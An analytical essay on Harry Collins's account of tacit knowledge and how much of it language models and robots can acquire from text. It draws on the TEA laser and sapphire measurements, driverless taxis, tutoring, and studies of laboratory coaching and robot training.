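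That last point makes "relational" a questionable name. If learners get all three kinds through their relations with other people, those relations don't set the first kind apart. It differs from the other two because neither the body nor society prevents anyone from stating the knowledge. The scheme also seems to have a gap. A mathematician may sense that a line of proof will fail before she can say why. She isn't keeping a secret or using a bodily skill, and her colleagues may not share the hunch. Collins could call the hunch relational because she may work out the reason later, but then the category has little to do with relations.

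Henry is friendlier to the scheme, and he applied it to a study he had nearly finished when he read the book. He and his colleagues filmed routine visits to the doctor and then interviewed the doctors and patients about the recordings. Most of their comments were about things they had failed to notice during the visit, and Henry classed these as relational. He thought a doctor's tone of voice might be somatic, since a patient who is talking and trying to remember symptoms may have no attention left for it. One patient said she was satisfied because her doctor was kinder than the last one, and Henry classed her judgment as collective.

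The patient easily stated this judgment, but Henry thinks nobody could state a general rule for predicting which doctors patients will find kind. Collective knowledge can therefore leave traces in text through many particular judgments, as the rule for "ever" does. Henry sorted the comments himself after the fact, so the study shows that a clinician can use the categories, but not that other people would sort the comments the same way.

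He also defends Polanyi's interest in knowing as a process against Collins's interest in knowledge as something people pass on. He thinks the same content may be tacit for one person and explicit for another, depending on how each relies on it. The threefold division is of little use to a doctor deciding on treatment, but someone asking what a machine could take over needs it. Collins more or less agrees, since he says he is interested in how knowledge spreads, not in individual insight.

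Lowney's deeper worry is that the scheme leaves collective knowledge unconnected to anything simpler. He would start with somatic knowledge, which people share with animals, and treat language and social judgment as growing out of it. Collins answers by comparing society to gravity in Newton's physics, which had evident effects though nobody could see or explain it. He uses society to explain other things without trying to explain society itself. That is a reasonable way to do sociology, but Newton could calculate gravity's effects, and Collins offers no comparable way to work out which tasks a machine will be unable to do.

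### Whether a group can possess knowledge

Stephen Turner, a philosopher of social science, denies that collective tacit knowledge exists. In *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* (2013), he argues that Collins confuses "social" with "collective". In Turner's view, the evidence shows that people learn by interacting with one another, which is a social fact, but not that a group possesses something its members share. He traces the mistake to the neo-Kantian philosophers, who argued that people must share certain presuppositions to understand one another, and then treated this logical claim as a factual discovery about groups.

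His alternative starts with individuals. A table in *Understanding the Tacit* (Turner, 2013) describes habits and skills as the tacit part of a larger whole, which also includes public activities, rituals and performances. Each individual adjusts to this whole. Suppose a new student attends her laboratory's weekly meetings and after a year can tell which results her colleagues will believe. Collins would say she has absorbed the group's knowledge. Turner would say she has formed her own habits by watching what her colleagues accept and reject and being corrected by them. Her habits may differ from another student's, as long as they lead to much the same verdicts.

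Collins (2016), in *Knowledge and what it says on the tin*, a reply to another critic, Moodey, compares societies to tins of paint, with people taking on the colour of the tin they are dipped into. He locates knowledge in the society, although only people know anything. His grandchildren in England will come to speak English without intending to learn it, but if they later want fluent French, they would do best to live among French people. He also claims that the cooking at an immigrant family's Italian restaurant won't stay good for more than a generation, because the family absorbs the ways of the society around it.

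These examples fit Turner's view about as well. A child who hears English all day will form English habits whether or not the language exists apart from its speakers, and a cook gets less correction from customers who no longer know the original dishes. No single speaker decides what is correct English, and any of them can be wrong, which favors Collins. But Turner can explain this by the other speakers' corrections. His account seems preferable because it explains the same facts without assuming that a language exists apart from its speakers. Collins could accept it and still insist that people must live among experts to learn from them.

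The dispute matters more for machines than for students. If Turner is right, a machine has to adjust to enough of what people do in public, including writing, rather than gain access to a shared possession. That would remove one reason to think a machine must lack collective knowledge, but it would leave open how much of the adjusting anyone can do from text.

### Driverless taxis

Collins called his division "a hostage to fortune" because events could prove it wrong, and driving has provided a test. In his view, a computer might control the car but would not cope with ordinary traffic, which requires understanding what other road users expect. Lowney considers Collins's discussion of driving in China one of the book's best examples of how several kinds of tacit knowledge combine. Collins also criticised the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, whose five-stage account of how people become expert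 drivers, he said, ignored the difference between sensory-motor and social expertise.

By 2026, computers had been driving in ordinary traffic for several years. Waymo, a sister company of Google, carries paying passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel, and the Chinese company Baidu has done the same in Wuhan. The cars work in areas the companies have chosen and prepared, and remote staff can advise a car when its software can't determine what to do. Even so, the cars merge, give way and get past double-parked vans among human drivers. If Collins claimed that no foreseeable kind of computer would do this, he was wrong.

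Collins might answer that the technology was not foreseeable. In 2011 he explained that he meant nobody would get there "by incremental steps from what we know now". But driverless cars look like the result of such steps. They rely heavily on neural networks, which, as Collins recounts, date from the 1950s and 1960s and revived largely because computing power became cheap. He had already discussed these networks in the book, where he compared their learning to the conditioning of animals.

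Another answer is that driving turned out to be less social than Collins thought. This seems partly right, since much of what a driver does on a road with marked lanes and working lights is nearly mimeomorphic. Chess offers a precedent. Dreyfus wrongly predicted that no computer would beat a grandmaster because he thought grandmasters grasped the board as a whole. Computers won by calculating a little further ahead, and chess needed less of the human approach than he had supposed. But if Collins reclassifies every task as less social once a machine can do it, his theory no longer predicts anything.

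Hind, a researcher at the University of Manchester, describes how Waymo's engineers deal with interaction between drivers by building "conflict typologies", which classify everyday encounters between road users so that the engineers can encode them. They seem to have made explicit some of the tacit knowledge that Collins regarded as collective, or at least enough of its visible effects for a car to get through a junction. The cars' success is therefore evidence against the claim that only a member of society can handle traffic, as well as against Collins's estimate of how social driving is.

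Collins could still argue that the cars depend on people for their social knowledge. Engineers who are members of society choose the categories, remote staff step in when a situation is strange, and other drivers make allowances for a hesitant taxi. Collins calls this help "repair" and thinks people do it for machines so often that they no longer notice. He may be right that some repair is necessary. If the traffic lights fail and drivers start waving one another through, a car may need a person to interpret the waving. But on an ordinary trip the car handles most encounters without remote help, so repair can't account for everything it does.

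A fairer test would determine how social a task is before a machine attempts it. One could take experienced drivers from Amsterdam to Beijing and record their mistakes in the first week as a rough measure of what depends on local convention. One could then move a driverless car between the same cities to see whether it makes the same mistakes, and how much new driving data it needs to stop making them. If engineers had to rewrite its rules by hand each time, this would support Collins. If the car adapted from recordings of local traffic alone, premise 3 of his argument would be true of people but place no limit on machines.

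## Knowledge that could be written down but was not: the TEA laser and the sapphire measurements

A model trained on text should be more likely to learn relational tacit knowledge than the other kinds, because nothing about the body or society prevents people from writing it down. Yet scientists often leave it out, even from papers meant to let others repeat their work. Collins saw this in two groups of physicists he studied almost thirty years apart. One group was building a new kind of laser, and the other was measuring how long vibrations last in a sapphire crystal.

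### Copying a laser

A gas laser passes an electric discharge through a gas, which excites the gas so that it can emit an intense beam. In the late 1960s many laboratories were trying to get more power by raising the pressure, but a discharge in dense gas tends to collapse into an arc, a thin channel like a small lightning bolt, and leave most of the gas unexcited. A Canadian defence laboratory solved this for carbon dioxide. It made the electrical pulse too short for an arc to build up and sent it across the beam's path instead of along it, which kept the voltage manageable. This transversely excited atmospheric-pressure laser, or TEA laser, first worked in 1968 but remained secret until 1970.

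By the summer of 1971, seven British laboratories had built a TEA laser or were trying to. Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, describes finding them by asking each laboratory for the names of others. He also sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country and searched grant applications and citations, but found no others. He interviewed members of all seven laboratories and later visited the five North American laboratories that had helped bring the technique to Britain. He calls the Canadian laboratory Origin and the most advanced British one, which also did defence research, Grimbledon. The equipment cost only £500 to £2,000, and someone who had built the simplest version before could build another in a few days.

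It was easy to tell whether a TEA laser worked. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins recalls that the beam could make the laboratory wall smoke. In other cases, scientists have disputed whether a replication worked. Pinch (2013), in *Tacit knowledge and realism and constructivism in the writings of Harry Collins*, sees a tension between the realism behind Collins's idea of tacit knowledge and the constructivism in his other work. The realism seems harmless at least for this laser, because success was so easy to recognize.

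Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, even counting preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded after Origin had all visited or telephoned one with a working laser, or exchanged staff with it. Collins drew twelve such links, and in four of them people moved between laboratories for a longer period. His respondents also described two failed attempts to learn from an intermediary who "had all the particulars" but had never built the device.

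The sample is small, and Collins doesn't say how many laboratories tried to work from paper alone. He also admits that the case probably suited his argument unusually well, since the field was so new that nobody had learned its skills as a student. Many attempts failed even after a visit, and one British group built what it took to be an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't get it to work and gave up. Contact wasn't strictly necessary either, because Grimbledon and a French laboratory were no more than six months behind Origin with a more advanced version. So the study shows that a competent laboratory would probably have failed with only the papers of the time, but it doesn't show that no paper could ever be enough.

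A better paper did appear while Collins was working. It included scale drawings, part numbers and instructions for making a tool to shape the electrodes. An American laboratory set out to follow it, but first telephoned the authors to ask whether the tolerances were really correct. Collins didn't yet know the outcome in 1974. In a later passage, quoted in Commoncog's *The Three Kinds of Tacit Knowledge*, he includes papers this detailed among those that were not enough. Success by the American laboratory would not have shown that the paper was enough, because the laboratory had also consulted the authors.

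### The capacitor on the bench

A TEA laser has a capacitor that stores charge and releases it through the gas between two electrodes. In a circuit diagram, a line joins the capacitor to the top electrode. Builders who had only the diagram put the capacitor on the bench, because it was big and heavy, and ran a lead up to the electrode. Those who had visited a working laboratory built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. Collins told Physics Today that the lasers with the capacitor on the bench looked right but wouldn't lase, because the long lead had too much inductance.

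Inductance is a circuit's opposition to changes in current, and a longer wire has more of it. Suppose a capacitor of capacitance *C*, charged to a voltage *V*, discharges through an inductance *L*. If one ignores resistance, the current reaches its peak after a time

*t* = (π/2)√(*LC*),

and the peak current is *V*√(*C*/*L*). To take some illustrative values, let the capacitor hold 20 nanofarads at 30,000 volts, and let the wire have one microhenry of inductance per metre, which is a rough rule of thumb. With a ten-centimetre lead, the current peaks after about 70 billionths of a second at some 13,000 amperes. With a metre of lead, it takes about 220 billionths of a second and peaks at only about 4,000 amperes. An arc therefore has three times as long to form before the current peaks. The difference in a real laser would be smaller, since its other parts have inductance too. But the design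 depended on speed, and a builder could lose that speed while following the diagram exactly. The lines in a circuit diagram don't represent lengths, because in most circuits the lengths don't matter.

Early laser builders used short leads before they generally understood the reason, copying them from existing designs "without knowing why", as Collins puts it in an article quoted in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*. The 1974 paper describes a similar case, in which a physicist at Origin could see from experience that another laboratory's laser worked because of the inductance of its transformer, which people then thought insignificant.

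Thornton objects that if nobody knew the lead mattered, it isn't clear what knowledge the builders had. Their leads were short because they had copied a design, and they weren't paying attention to length. Collins thinks such puzzles disappear if knowing something means knowing how to do something, so that anyone who can ride a bicycle knows how to ride it. This account fits the cyclist, who corrects herself when she tips, better than a builder who might have lengthened the lead to get around a shelf. Thornton seems right about the builders, who passed on the short lead before any of them knew it solved a problem.

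Laboratories could also mislead each other with what they did put into words. One source laboratory supplied equations for the curved shape of the electrodes, known as a Rogowski profile, and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. A laboratory that tried to follow the equations could not overcome the difficulties. Another British laboratory filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both succeeded completely. Collins estimates that collaboration between the British laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000. A model trained only on the equations could not have learned that banister rail was good enough.

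### How long sapphire rings

The quality factor, *Q*, measures how slowly a vibrating object loses energy, so a bell with a high *Q* rings for a long time. It equals 2π times the stored energy divided by the energy lost in each cycle. If the object vibrates at frequency *f*, its amplitude after a time *t* is

*A* = *A*₀e^(−π*ft*/*Q*),

where *A*₀ is the amplitude at the start. Physicists who build detectors for gravitational waves, which are tiny ripples in space, wanted mirrors with a very high *Q*. Such a mirror vibrates at a very pure tone, so less of its vibration spreads into the range of frequencies where they are looking for a signal.

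For about twenty years, Vladimir Braginsky's group at Moscow State University had been reporting values up to 4 × 10⁸ for sapphire at room temperature. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to repeat this, but until the summer of 1999 nobody outside Moscow got above about 5 × 10⁷. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, follows the Glasgow group, whose crystals vibrated about 40,000 times a second. At Moscow's best *Q*, such a crystal would take some 37 minutes to fall to half its amplitude. (The paper says ringing times can be tens of years, but this doesn't fit the frequency it gives. Collins may have read *Q* as a number of seconds.)

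To measure *Q*, the physicists hung a small sapphire cylinder in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber. They set it ringing with an electric field, switched the field off and watched the vibration fade with a laser. The thread, the clamp holding it and the remaining air all take energy from the crystal, and these losses add up:

1/*Q*(measured) = 1/*Q*(crystal) + 1/*Q*(everything else).

If a Western crystal was as good as Moscow's best and still gave a Q of 5 × 10⁷, seven-eighths of the loss was happening outside the crystal. Mistakes tend to add loss and make the result too low, so the Western failures didn't refute the Russian measurements. Some Western scientists still doubted those measurements, and others wondered whether the Russians had special crystals.

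In the summer of 1998, members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow. A Russian physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov then worked in Glasgow for a week, but neither visit produced a high *Q*. He left a piece of sapphire behind, and the group spent three weeks trying twenty ways of suspending it without measuring a *Q* above about 2 × 10⁷. When they emailed him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and replied that this piece wasn't as good as he had said. The group's leader still trusted Checkhov, having seen his adjustments improve the apparatus and his predictions come true. Checkhov returned in 1999 with another piece. After another week's work, the group measured a *Q* above 10⁸, and one of its members later repeated this at Stanford with no Russian present.

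Some of what Glasgow had learned was about how long to spend on measurements. When several runs gave the same *Q*, the group had been tempted to accept that value, but Checkhov would keep making tiny changes for days. He also halved the two and a half hours that Glasgow had spent pumping air out of the chamber before each measurement, by accepting a poorer vacuum until the final run. He hung the crystal on fine Chinese silk instead of the steel piano wire Glasgow had used, and he kept the thread very short, which made it less likely to vibrate in time with the crystal and drain its energy.

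The thread also needed grease to prevent friction where it touched the crystal. Checkhov sometimes rubbed lard into a thicker thread, wiped most of it off, and hung the crystal in that thread long enough to leave a faint ring of grease. He then rehung the crystal on the fine silk, which rested in the ring. At other times he just ran the silk across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow physicists adopted the ear method but found that some people's skin was too dry, so they recorded in their notebook whose grease was on which thread.

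In July 1999, soon after Glasgow's success, an Australian group briefly reported an independent replication using tungsten wire. As with the laser, learning from a successful group was a good way to succeed but apparently not the only one.

### Why nobody had written it down

Deliberate concealment explains part of the laser builders' trouble. A member of Origin told Collins that an article always contains enough to prove you have done something but never enough to let anyone else do it. Some hosts answered every question visitors asked but volunteered nothing. "I've always told the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth," one scientist said. Smaller laboratories worried that larger ones would take their ideas and develop them faster. Grimbledon was so far ahead that it had little to fear, and it gave the most help.

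Whether a secret is tacit depends on whose point of view one takes. Gourlay, in *'Tacit knowledge'*, argues that some empirical researchers use the term for things that people know explicitly. A scientist who withholds a trick seems to be an example, since he could state it whenever he liked. But a model that has read everything he published still has not read the trick.

Mismatched salience can keep knowledge from being passed on even when nobody is hiding anything, because the expert doesn't think to mention something and the learner doesn't know to ask about it. Physicists don't usually report the vacuum they used in trial runs, because it seems to have no bearing on the result. A drawing in a book by the Moscow group even showed Checkhov's short thread, but Collins points out that readers could easily take the drawing as schematic. People who put the capacitor on the bench had a related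 problem, since to use a diagram they needed to know which features of the real apparatus it left out.

Collins calls other knowledge ostensive, because it has to be pointed at or felt. The Moscow group's book, published in English in 1985, also said that a fatty film, such as pork fat, was important where the thread met the crystal. So the need for grease was no secret, and Glasgow had been using a commercial grease, but the book couldn't convey how much to apply. While Collins was watching, a Glasgow physicist looked at the band of grease on a crystal and said a slightly low reading was due to there not being quite enough. He had no words for the right amount. That may only mean that nobody had tried to measure it, since the thickness of a film can be measured. But until someone has a reason to do so, a new member of the group has to learn the right amount by looking at the film.

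Sometimes the expert himself doesn't know that what he does is important, and a visitor picks up the habit without either of them noticing. Collins calls this unrecognised knowledge, and the short lead was probably an example for many early builders. It is the hardest of these cases for anyone trying to write things down, because neither a willing expert nor a good interviewer can help. Someone has to discover why the procedure works, or at least notice that it fails when people do it differently. (Collins adds a fifth category for abilities like speaking one's native language grammatically, but he thinks it played no major part here because the two groups already shared the language of science.)

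Collins also suggests that papers include a detail they leave out, which is how hard the experiment was. In his made-up example, the first success took 165 runs over 17 months, and each new sample then took about seven runs. A laboratory with this information would know not to give up after twenty runs. Including it would take only a few lines, but Collins concedes that scientists might see it as an admission of weakness, because the conventions of scientific writing make research look effortless.

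### What text contains now

The rule about the lead is now in print, at least in interviews with Collins. Hobbyists also write about inductance. Hackaday's *No Doorknobs Needed for This Nitrogen Laser Build* (2020) describes home-made TEA lasers by Les Wright, who used surplus "doorknob" capacitors, which have very low stray inductance. Hackaday's *How About a Nice Cuppa TEA Laser* (2020) calls TEA lasers "dead easy to make". But Wright's lasers run on nitrogen or air, so these articles don't show whether current guides to the carbon dioxide version give the lead's maximum length.

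A reader who knows that stray inductance must be low, and that longer wires have more of it, may not need the rule to work out where to put the capacitor. A language model might do the same, but by applying stated physics rather than recovering tacit knowledge. The formulas for inductance were already in textbooks in 1971, but the builders had no reason to suspect the lead. Their problem was closer to that of Ryle's weak chess player, who knew the maxims but couldn't see which one applied.

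Collins doesn't expect writing to catch up with practice. He argued in the sapphire paper that as long as science keeps developing, new experiments will go through a stage in which nobody fully understands them, and scientists will pass on some of the necessary skills only tacitly. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) likewise holds that some tacit knowledge becomes explicit as a science develops, "but never all of it". This implies that new unwritten knowledge keeps appearing, though neither of Collins's case studies measures whether it appears as fast as scientists write down the old. Even if it appears more slowly, a text-trained model would tend to be least reliable about the newest experiments.

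### Inferring rules from what experts do

If experts can't or don't say what they know, a language model might be able to work it out from their recorded behaviour. Cho, Funk and colleagues tested this on mathematics tutoring in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026). They used an existing collection of conversations with first- to fifth-grade pupils. Each conversation stops at a pupil's mistake and comes with a reply from a novice tutor and another from an expert teacher.

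The researchers put 320 of these conversations into the prompt of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and asked it to extract the experts' thinking as a list of steps. The model's weights didn't change, so this tests what a trained model can infer from examples in its prompt, not what it learns in training. They compared these steps with a three-step scheme that Wang and colleagues had developed earlier by interviewing four expert tutors, and with steps that GPT-4o wrote without seeing any conversations.

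In one experiment, GPT-4o followed each set of steps to respond to mistakes in 122 new conversations. It then scored the responses from 0 to 10 for usefulness, caring and sounding human. Responses based on the steps it had inferred from conversations scored 0.25 points higher on average than those based on the interviews. In the other experiment, 456 people who had never tutored mathematics studied one set of steps, or none, and each responded to five mistakes. GPT-4o scored these responses for usefulness and caring only.

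| Guidance given to the novices | Participants | Average points behind the experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 0.84 |
| Steps GPT-4o wrote without conversations | 85 | 0.48 |
| Steps from conversations, limited to three | 94 | 0.46 |
| Scheme from interviews with experts | 87 | 0.43 |
| Steps from conversations, any number | 91 | −0.09 |

The last group scored significantly higher than each of the others, and its score was statistically indistinguishable from the experts'. Its advantage over the group with the interview scheme came from caring, and the two groups did not differ significantly in usefulness. One of the inferred steps was to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort, and about 60 per cent of the last group's answers opened with something like "Great job" or "Good try". The experts could surely have described this step if asked. The interview scheme does mention encouragement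 as one of ten possible strategies, so this looks more like mismatched salience than knowledge nobody could put into words.

Other checks gave mixed results. GPT-4o's answers scored about as well overall when it followed general tips from a college's tutor-training page as when it followed the inferred steps, although the inferred steps did better on usefulness. This result held when a model from another company did the scoring. Eight experienced tutors rated a sample of answers, and their ratings agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's overall (rank correlation 0.71) but less well on usefulness (0.54). Giving the model only one to three conversations produced weaker and less stable results. Cho and colleagues take this as evidence that the model was learning how the experts decide and not just copying their style, but a style can also take several examples to learn. The study didn't measure whether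 any pupil learned more mathematics.

Tutoring of this kind also suits the method because the tutor acts entirely in words, so a transcript records nearly everything she does. To infer the rule about the capacitor in the same way, a model would need records of both working and failed lasers, with each one's lead length. Builders had little reason to note the length before they suspected it mattered, and the British group that gave up on its copy had no working laser to write about. Photographs would have shown where the capacitor was, but Collins thought there was probably an etiquette that kept laboratory visitors from taking them, though they could remember what they saw.

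## Manual skill at the laboratory bench

A laboratory notebook, unlike a transcript of tutoring, leaves out most of what matters, because it records little of what a scientist does with her hands. Some of this is easy to state, such as that she releases the pipette's plunger slowly. The rest is what Collins calls somatic tacit knowledge, which people can't state, or can't learn from a statement, because of how human bodies and brains work.

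A micropipette draws up a set volume of liquid as the user releases a plunger. If she releases it too fast, she draws in air, and if she first presses past the stop, she takes up too much liquid. With experience, she feels the stop under her thumb and notices that the liquid in the tip looks low before she thinks about why. When a biologist dissects a fruit-fly larva, the microscope magnifies both the larva and the tremor of her hands. She steadies her wrists on the bench and eases off when the tissue stretches in the way that usually comes before a tear. A physicist aligning a laser turns the screws on two mirrors until the beam passes through two small apertures. Turning either mirror can shift the beam at both apertures, so she has to learn how far to turn one before correcting with the other.

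Polanyi described how this sort of touch develops. Someone exploring a cavity with a probe at first feels it jerk against his fingers, but with practice he feels the object at the probe's tip. Polanyi also cited a more extreme case, an experiment published by Hefferline and colleagues in 1959, in which people learned to silence an unpleasant noise with a muscle twitch too slight for them to feel. The experimenters detected the twitch by amplifying the muscle's electrical signal a million times. An instrument can therefore sometimes record a bodily skill that the person can't report.

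### Why the bicycle formula doesn't teach a rider

Polanyi's steering rule for cyclists follows from the forces on a bicycle in a turn. When a rider leans into a curve, gravity tips her further over and centrifugal force pushes her back up. According to the Swiss Physical Society's *Physics of bicycle riding*, they balance when their sum points along the line from her centre of mass to the wheels' contact with the ground. For a lean of angle α, a speed *v* and a curve of radius *r*, this means that

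tan α = *v*²/(*gr*),

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. For small angles tan α is nearly equal to α in radians, so *r* is roughly *v*²/(*g*α), which is Polanyi's rule. A rider who tips by five degrees at five metres per second needs a curve with a radius of about 29 metres. At half the speed she needs one of about 7 metres.

Steering along that curve only stops the rider from tipping further. To come upright, she has to steer into a tighter curve and then straighten out. The rule also fails when she is barely moving, because the centrifugal force falls with the square of her speed. At that point, a related force from turning the handlebars quickly keeps her balanced.

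Within those limits the formula is correct, but, as Collins pointed out, a rider would fall before she finished the calculation. If we treat her and the bicycle as a weight balanced a metre above the ground, a lean of one degree grows to about eleven degrees in a second unless she steers. She needs roughly a fifth of that second to react, and doing the sum would take her attention off the bicycle. Although the formula describes what keeps a bicycle up, practised riders don't seem to follow it. Recordings of blindfolded people on a bicycle stripped of its self-steering suggest that they mostly turn the handlebars according to how fast they are tipping, after a short delay, and add brief shoves to change direction.

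The fast-reacting robot that Collins imagined would need a control program and sensors to measure the bicycle's lean and speed. A language model that had learned the physics from textbooks could probably write much of that program. The textbooks would therefore contain nearly enough for the robot to ride, though they would hardly help a person do so.

If the obstacle is human reaction and attention, text should be more useful for slow tasks than for fast ones. A laser beam stays put while the physicist reads her next instruction, so a good guide can take her through the whole alignment, even if she is clumsy at first. Pipetting is almost as easy to learn this way, because a beginner can go slowly and weigh what she dispensed (100 microlitres of water should weigh about 100 milligrams). Dissection is more like cycling, because the tissue tears before she can look anything up. She can still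 learn from text what a good dissection looks like and which mistakes to watch for, and Polanyi accepted that studying the separate movements of a skill may be useful in training, but she will have to ruin some larvae as she learns. A machine would learn less from text about dissection than about cycling, since nobody has an equation for when a particular membrane will tear.

### Describing, coaching and performing

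A model might describe a bench skill, coach a person through it, or perform it with a robot. These abilities are easy to confuse because a fluent description of pipetting sounds like it came from someone who can pipette.

Text may be enough for a model to describe a manual skill, provided somebody has noticed what matters and written it down. Coaching also requires a learner who is willing to practise and some way for the model to find out what she is doing. A learner using a pipette can type that her volumes keep coming out low, but if she hasn't noticed a bubble in the tip, she won't mention it, and the model can only list possible causes. A photograph would show the bubble, and a video might show her thumb moving too fast. To perform the skill, a model needs a robot with motors, position sensors and usually force sensors, and a way to turn the model's output into movements. Engineers can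 program the movements or train the robot on demonstrations.

### A trial with novices

Written tests of laboratory knowledge mostly measure how well people can describe the work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of coaching by language models. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025 they worked in a real laboratory without an instructor, in 39 sessions of four hours. A control group of 76 could use the web, including YouTube. The other 77 could also use the leading language models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Everyone attempted five tasks, beginning with pipetting, that together modelled a virology workflow. The staff who judged the results didn't know which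 group a sample came from.

Four people with language models (5.2 per cent) and five in the control group (6.6 per cent) completed the three core tasks, which was the trial's main outcome. The groups did not differ significantly on this outcome or on any single task. But so few people completed all three that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

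After seeing these results, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which combines the data with starting assumptions to give a range of probable effects. They estimated that access to language models made a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both a slight disadvantage and a substantial benefit, but a very large benefit is unlikely. The group with language models was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. That looks like a real but modest advantage, though the steps aren't independent, since anyone who drops out early misses all the later ones.

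The control group had the web's written instructions and videos, so the trial measured what a chatbot added to those. About 60 per cent of the people with language models uploaded images, so the coaching wasn't purely textual. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstration may convey things like sterile technique better than written exchanges do. This seems plausible, but the ratings show only what people found helpful.

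The control group's success at growing cells may be better evidence about somatic knowledge than the main result. Biologists usually learn cell culture from a mentor, because it takes clean handling and the ability to see whether the cells are healthy. Yet 55 per cent of the control group succeeded without a teacher, many more than the organisers expected, as did 69 per cent of those with language models. Pipetting sounds simpler but gave participants more trouble at the start. So few met the 5 per cent error standard that the organisers added a looser 10 per cent standard on the second day so that participants could move on. Scientists do not seem very good at guessing which bench skills need a teacher.

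Some failures had little to do with manual skill. When the task was to choose DNA fragments, the models frequently gave wrong sequences and reagents, and a better model could correct these errors without any grasp of touch or timing. The trial is also more than a year old. GPT-5 became available to the participants only in August 2025, with about two weeks left, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures to estimate the abilities of later systems. Newer models may well give better guidance, especially from pictures. They would still depend on what the learner chose to show them, and 40 per cent of the people with language models never uploaded an image.

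### Recording people at work

*LabOS* (Cong, Smerkous and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a researcher wears smart glasses that send video to a model every few seconds and display its advice. To test existing models, the team collected more than 200 recordings of real laboratory work by seven researchers. Experts marked each step and each mistake, such as a lapse in sterile technique or a wrong waiting time. The best of four general models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 2.86 out of 5 at reconstructing the procedure from the video. The leading models scored about 2 out of 5 at identifying mistakes.

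Cong and colleagues then trained their own model on these recordings and on existing collections of laboratory videos. Its largest version detected errors with over 90 per cent accuracy on videos held back from training. That figure isn't directly comparable with a score out of 5, but the model also beat GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 on the same measures. So general models' weakness at watching bench work was at least partly due to a lack of suitable training data. The accuracy might be lower in an unfamiliar laboratory, particularly if the same seven people appeared in both the training and the test videos.

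The group also used recordings of experts to coach junior scientists through a procedure for getting a gene into cells, and the juniors achieved over 80 per cent efficiency. Le Cong, who leads the project, says in Scientific American's *AI-powered smart goggles are helping novice scientists perform like experts* that he couldn't tell the results of juniors with a week's training from those of experts. There was no comparison group of juniors taught in the usual way, so it's hard to know how much the glasses contributed.

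There is a comparison group in Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Co-Embodied Intelligence for Scientific Experimentation and Manufacturing*, though not a demanding one. They recorded experts making microscopic devices in a Harvard cleanroom, using goggles that can track the hands and eyes as well as take video. Their software matched each recording to the steps of the written procedure and used it to guide novices. In one task the novices had to spin a wafer so that a liquid spread into a film of the right thickness. Guided novices got it right the first time, while novices with only the equipment manual produced broken films or ones far outside the target. A human teacher, or even a good video, would have been a harder test than a manual. (The senior author, Jia Liu, is a co-founder of a company called AIScientists.)

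Their system also caught an average of 96 per cent of errors in a test with four kinds of mistake: opening a chamber before it reached the right vacuum, entering the wrong settings, starting before the setup was complete, and stopping too soon. A model that received only the current picture and the list of steps did much worse. This makes sense, because a picture of someone opening a chamber doesn't show how long she waited, and the full system kept a record of earlier events. But none of these mistakes is a failure of touch or steadiness. The written procedure already contained the correct settings and order, and the system mainly gave people the right information at the right moment. This coaching is useful, but much of the knowledge it conveyed was explicit.

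Video can capture more than this. Cong and colleagues reconstructed the movements of a hand and its pipette in three dimensions, although they needed an extra program to put the two on the same scale. Their reconstruction still doesn't measure how hard the thumb presses. For the biologist with her forceps, force may be most of the skill, and recording it would take sensors in the tool or the glove. Recognising which objects are where also remains difficult in some settings. *Multimodal AI agents for capturing and sharing laboratory practice* describes a system that turns researchers' videos into written protocols for analysing proteins, and reports that the system's spatial recognition still needs improvement.

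### Training robots

*Compact Task-Aligned Imitation Learning for Laboratory Automation* (2026) explains that engineers typically design a laboratory robot's movements in advance and connect the robot to particular machines. Fewer robots use imitation learning, in which a person guides the robot through a task many times and a network learns to predict the next movement from camera and joint-sensor data. This resembles training a language model to predict the next word, but with movements instead of text and far less data.

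*Pipette* (2026) compares three such networks on twelve simulated laboratory tasks. It starts from 30 human demonstrations and adds variations that the simulator generated and checked. These variations often improved success, especially in handling samples and operating equipment. The failures involved grasping small objects, working close to the bench surface, placing things precisely and keeping stable contact, and human beginners have trouble with much the same things. Two of the three networks build on models already trained on pictures and text. That training can help a robot interpret an instruction to put a tube in a rack, but the robot has to learn the movement from the demonstrations.

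A robot also has to detect when a step has gone wrong. *LabRobFail* (2026) tests this with robot failures in an automated chemistry laboratory. Four fairly small, openly available models that interpret images correctly judged whether a failure had occurred 47 to 60 per cent of the time, which is close to guessing if half the cases were failures. They correctly identified when it occurred only 6 to 14 per cent of the time. Larger models may do better, and so may models trained for the purpose, as they did on the recordings of human researchers. *Pipette*'s robots have so far worked only in a simulator, where a tube is wet or slightly out of round only if a programmer makes it so.

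## Techniques built into kits, instruments and standard protocols

Nearly all laboratories use techniques that no longer take much skill. In the 1970s, a biologist who wanted to purify DNA mixed her own solutions and learned from colleagues how roughly she could handle the solutions. Today she can buy them ready-mixed and follow a page or two of instructions. Sociologists use the term black-boxing for building a technique into a kit, instrument or fixed procedure so that users don't need to understand it. Bruno Latour and others in science studies made the term familiar in the 1980s, borrowing it from engineers, who draw a box in place of a complicated mechanism when they need to know only its inputs and outputs.

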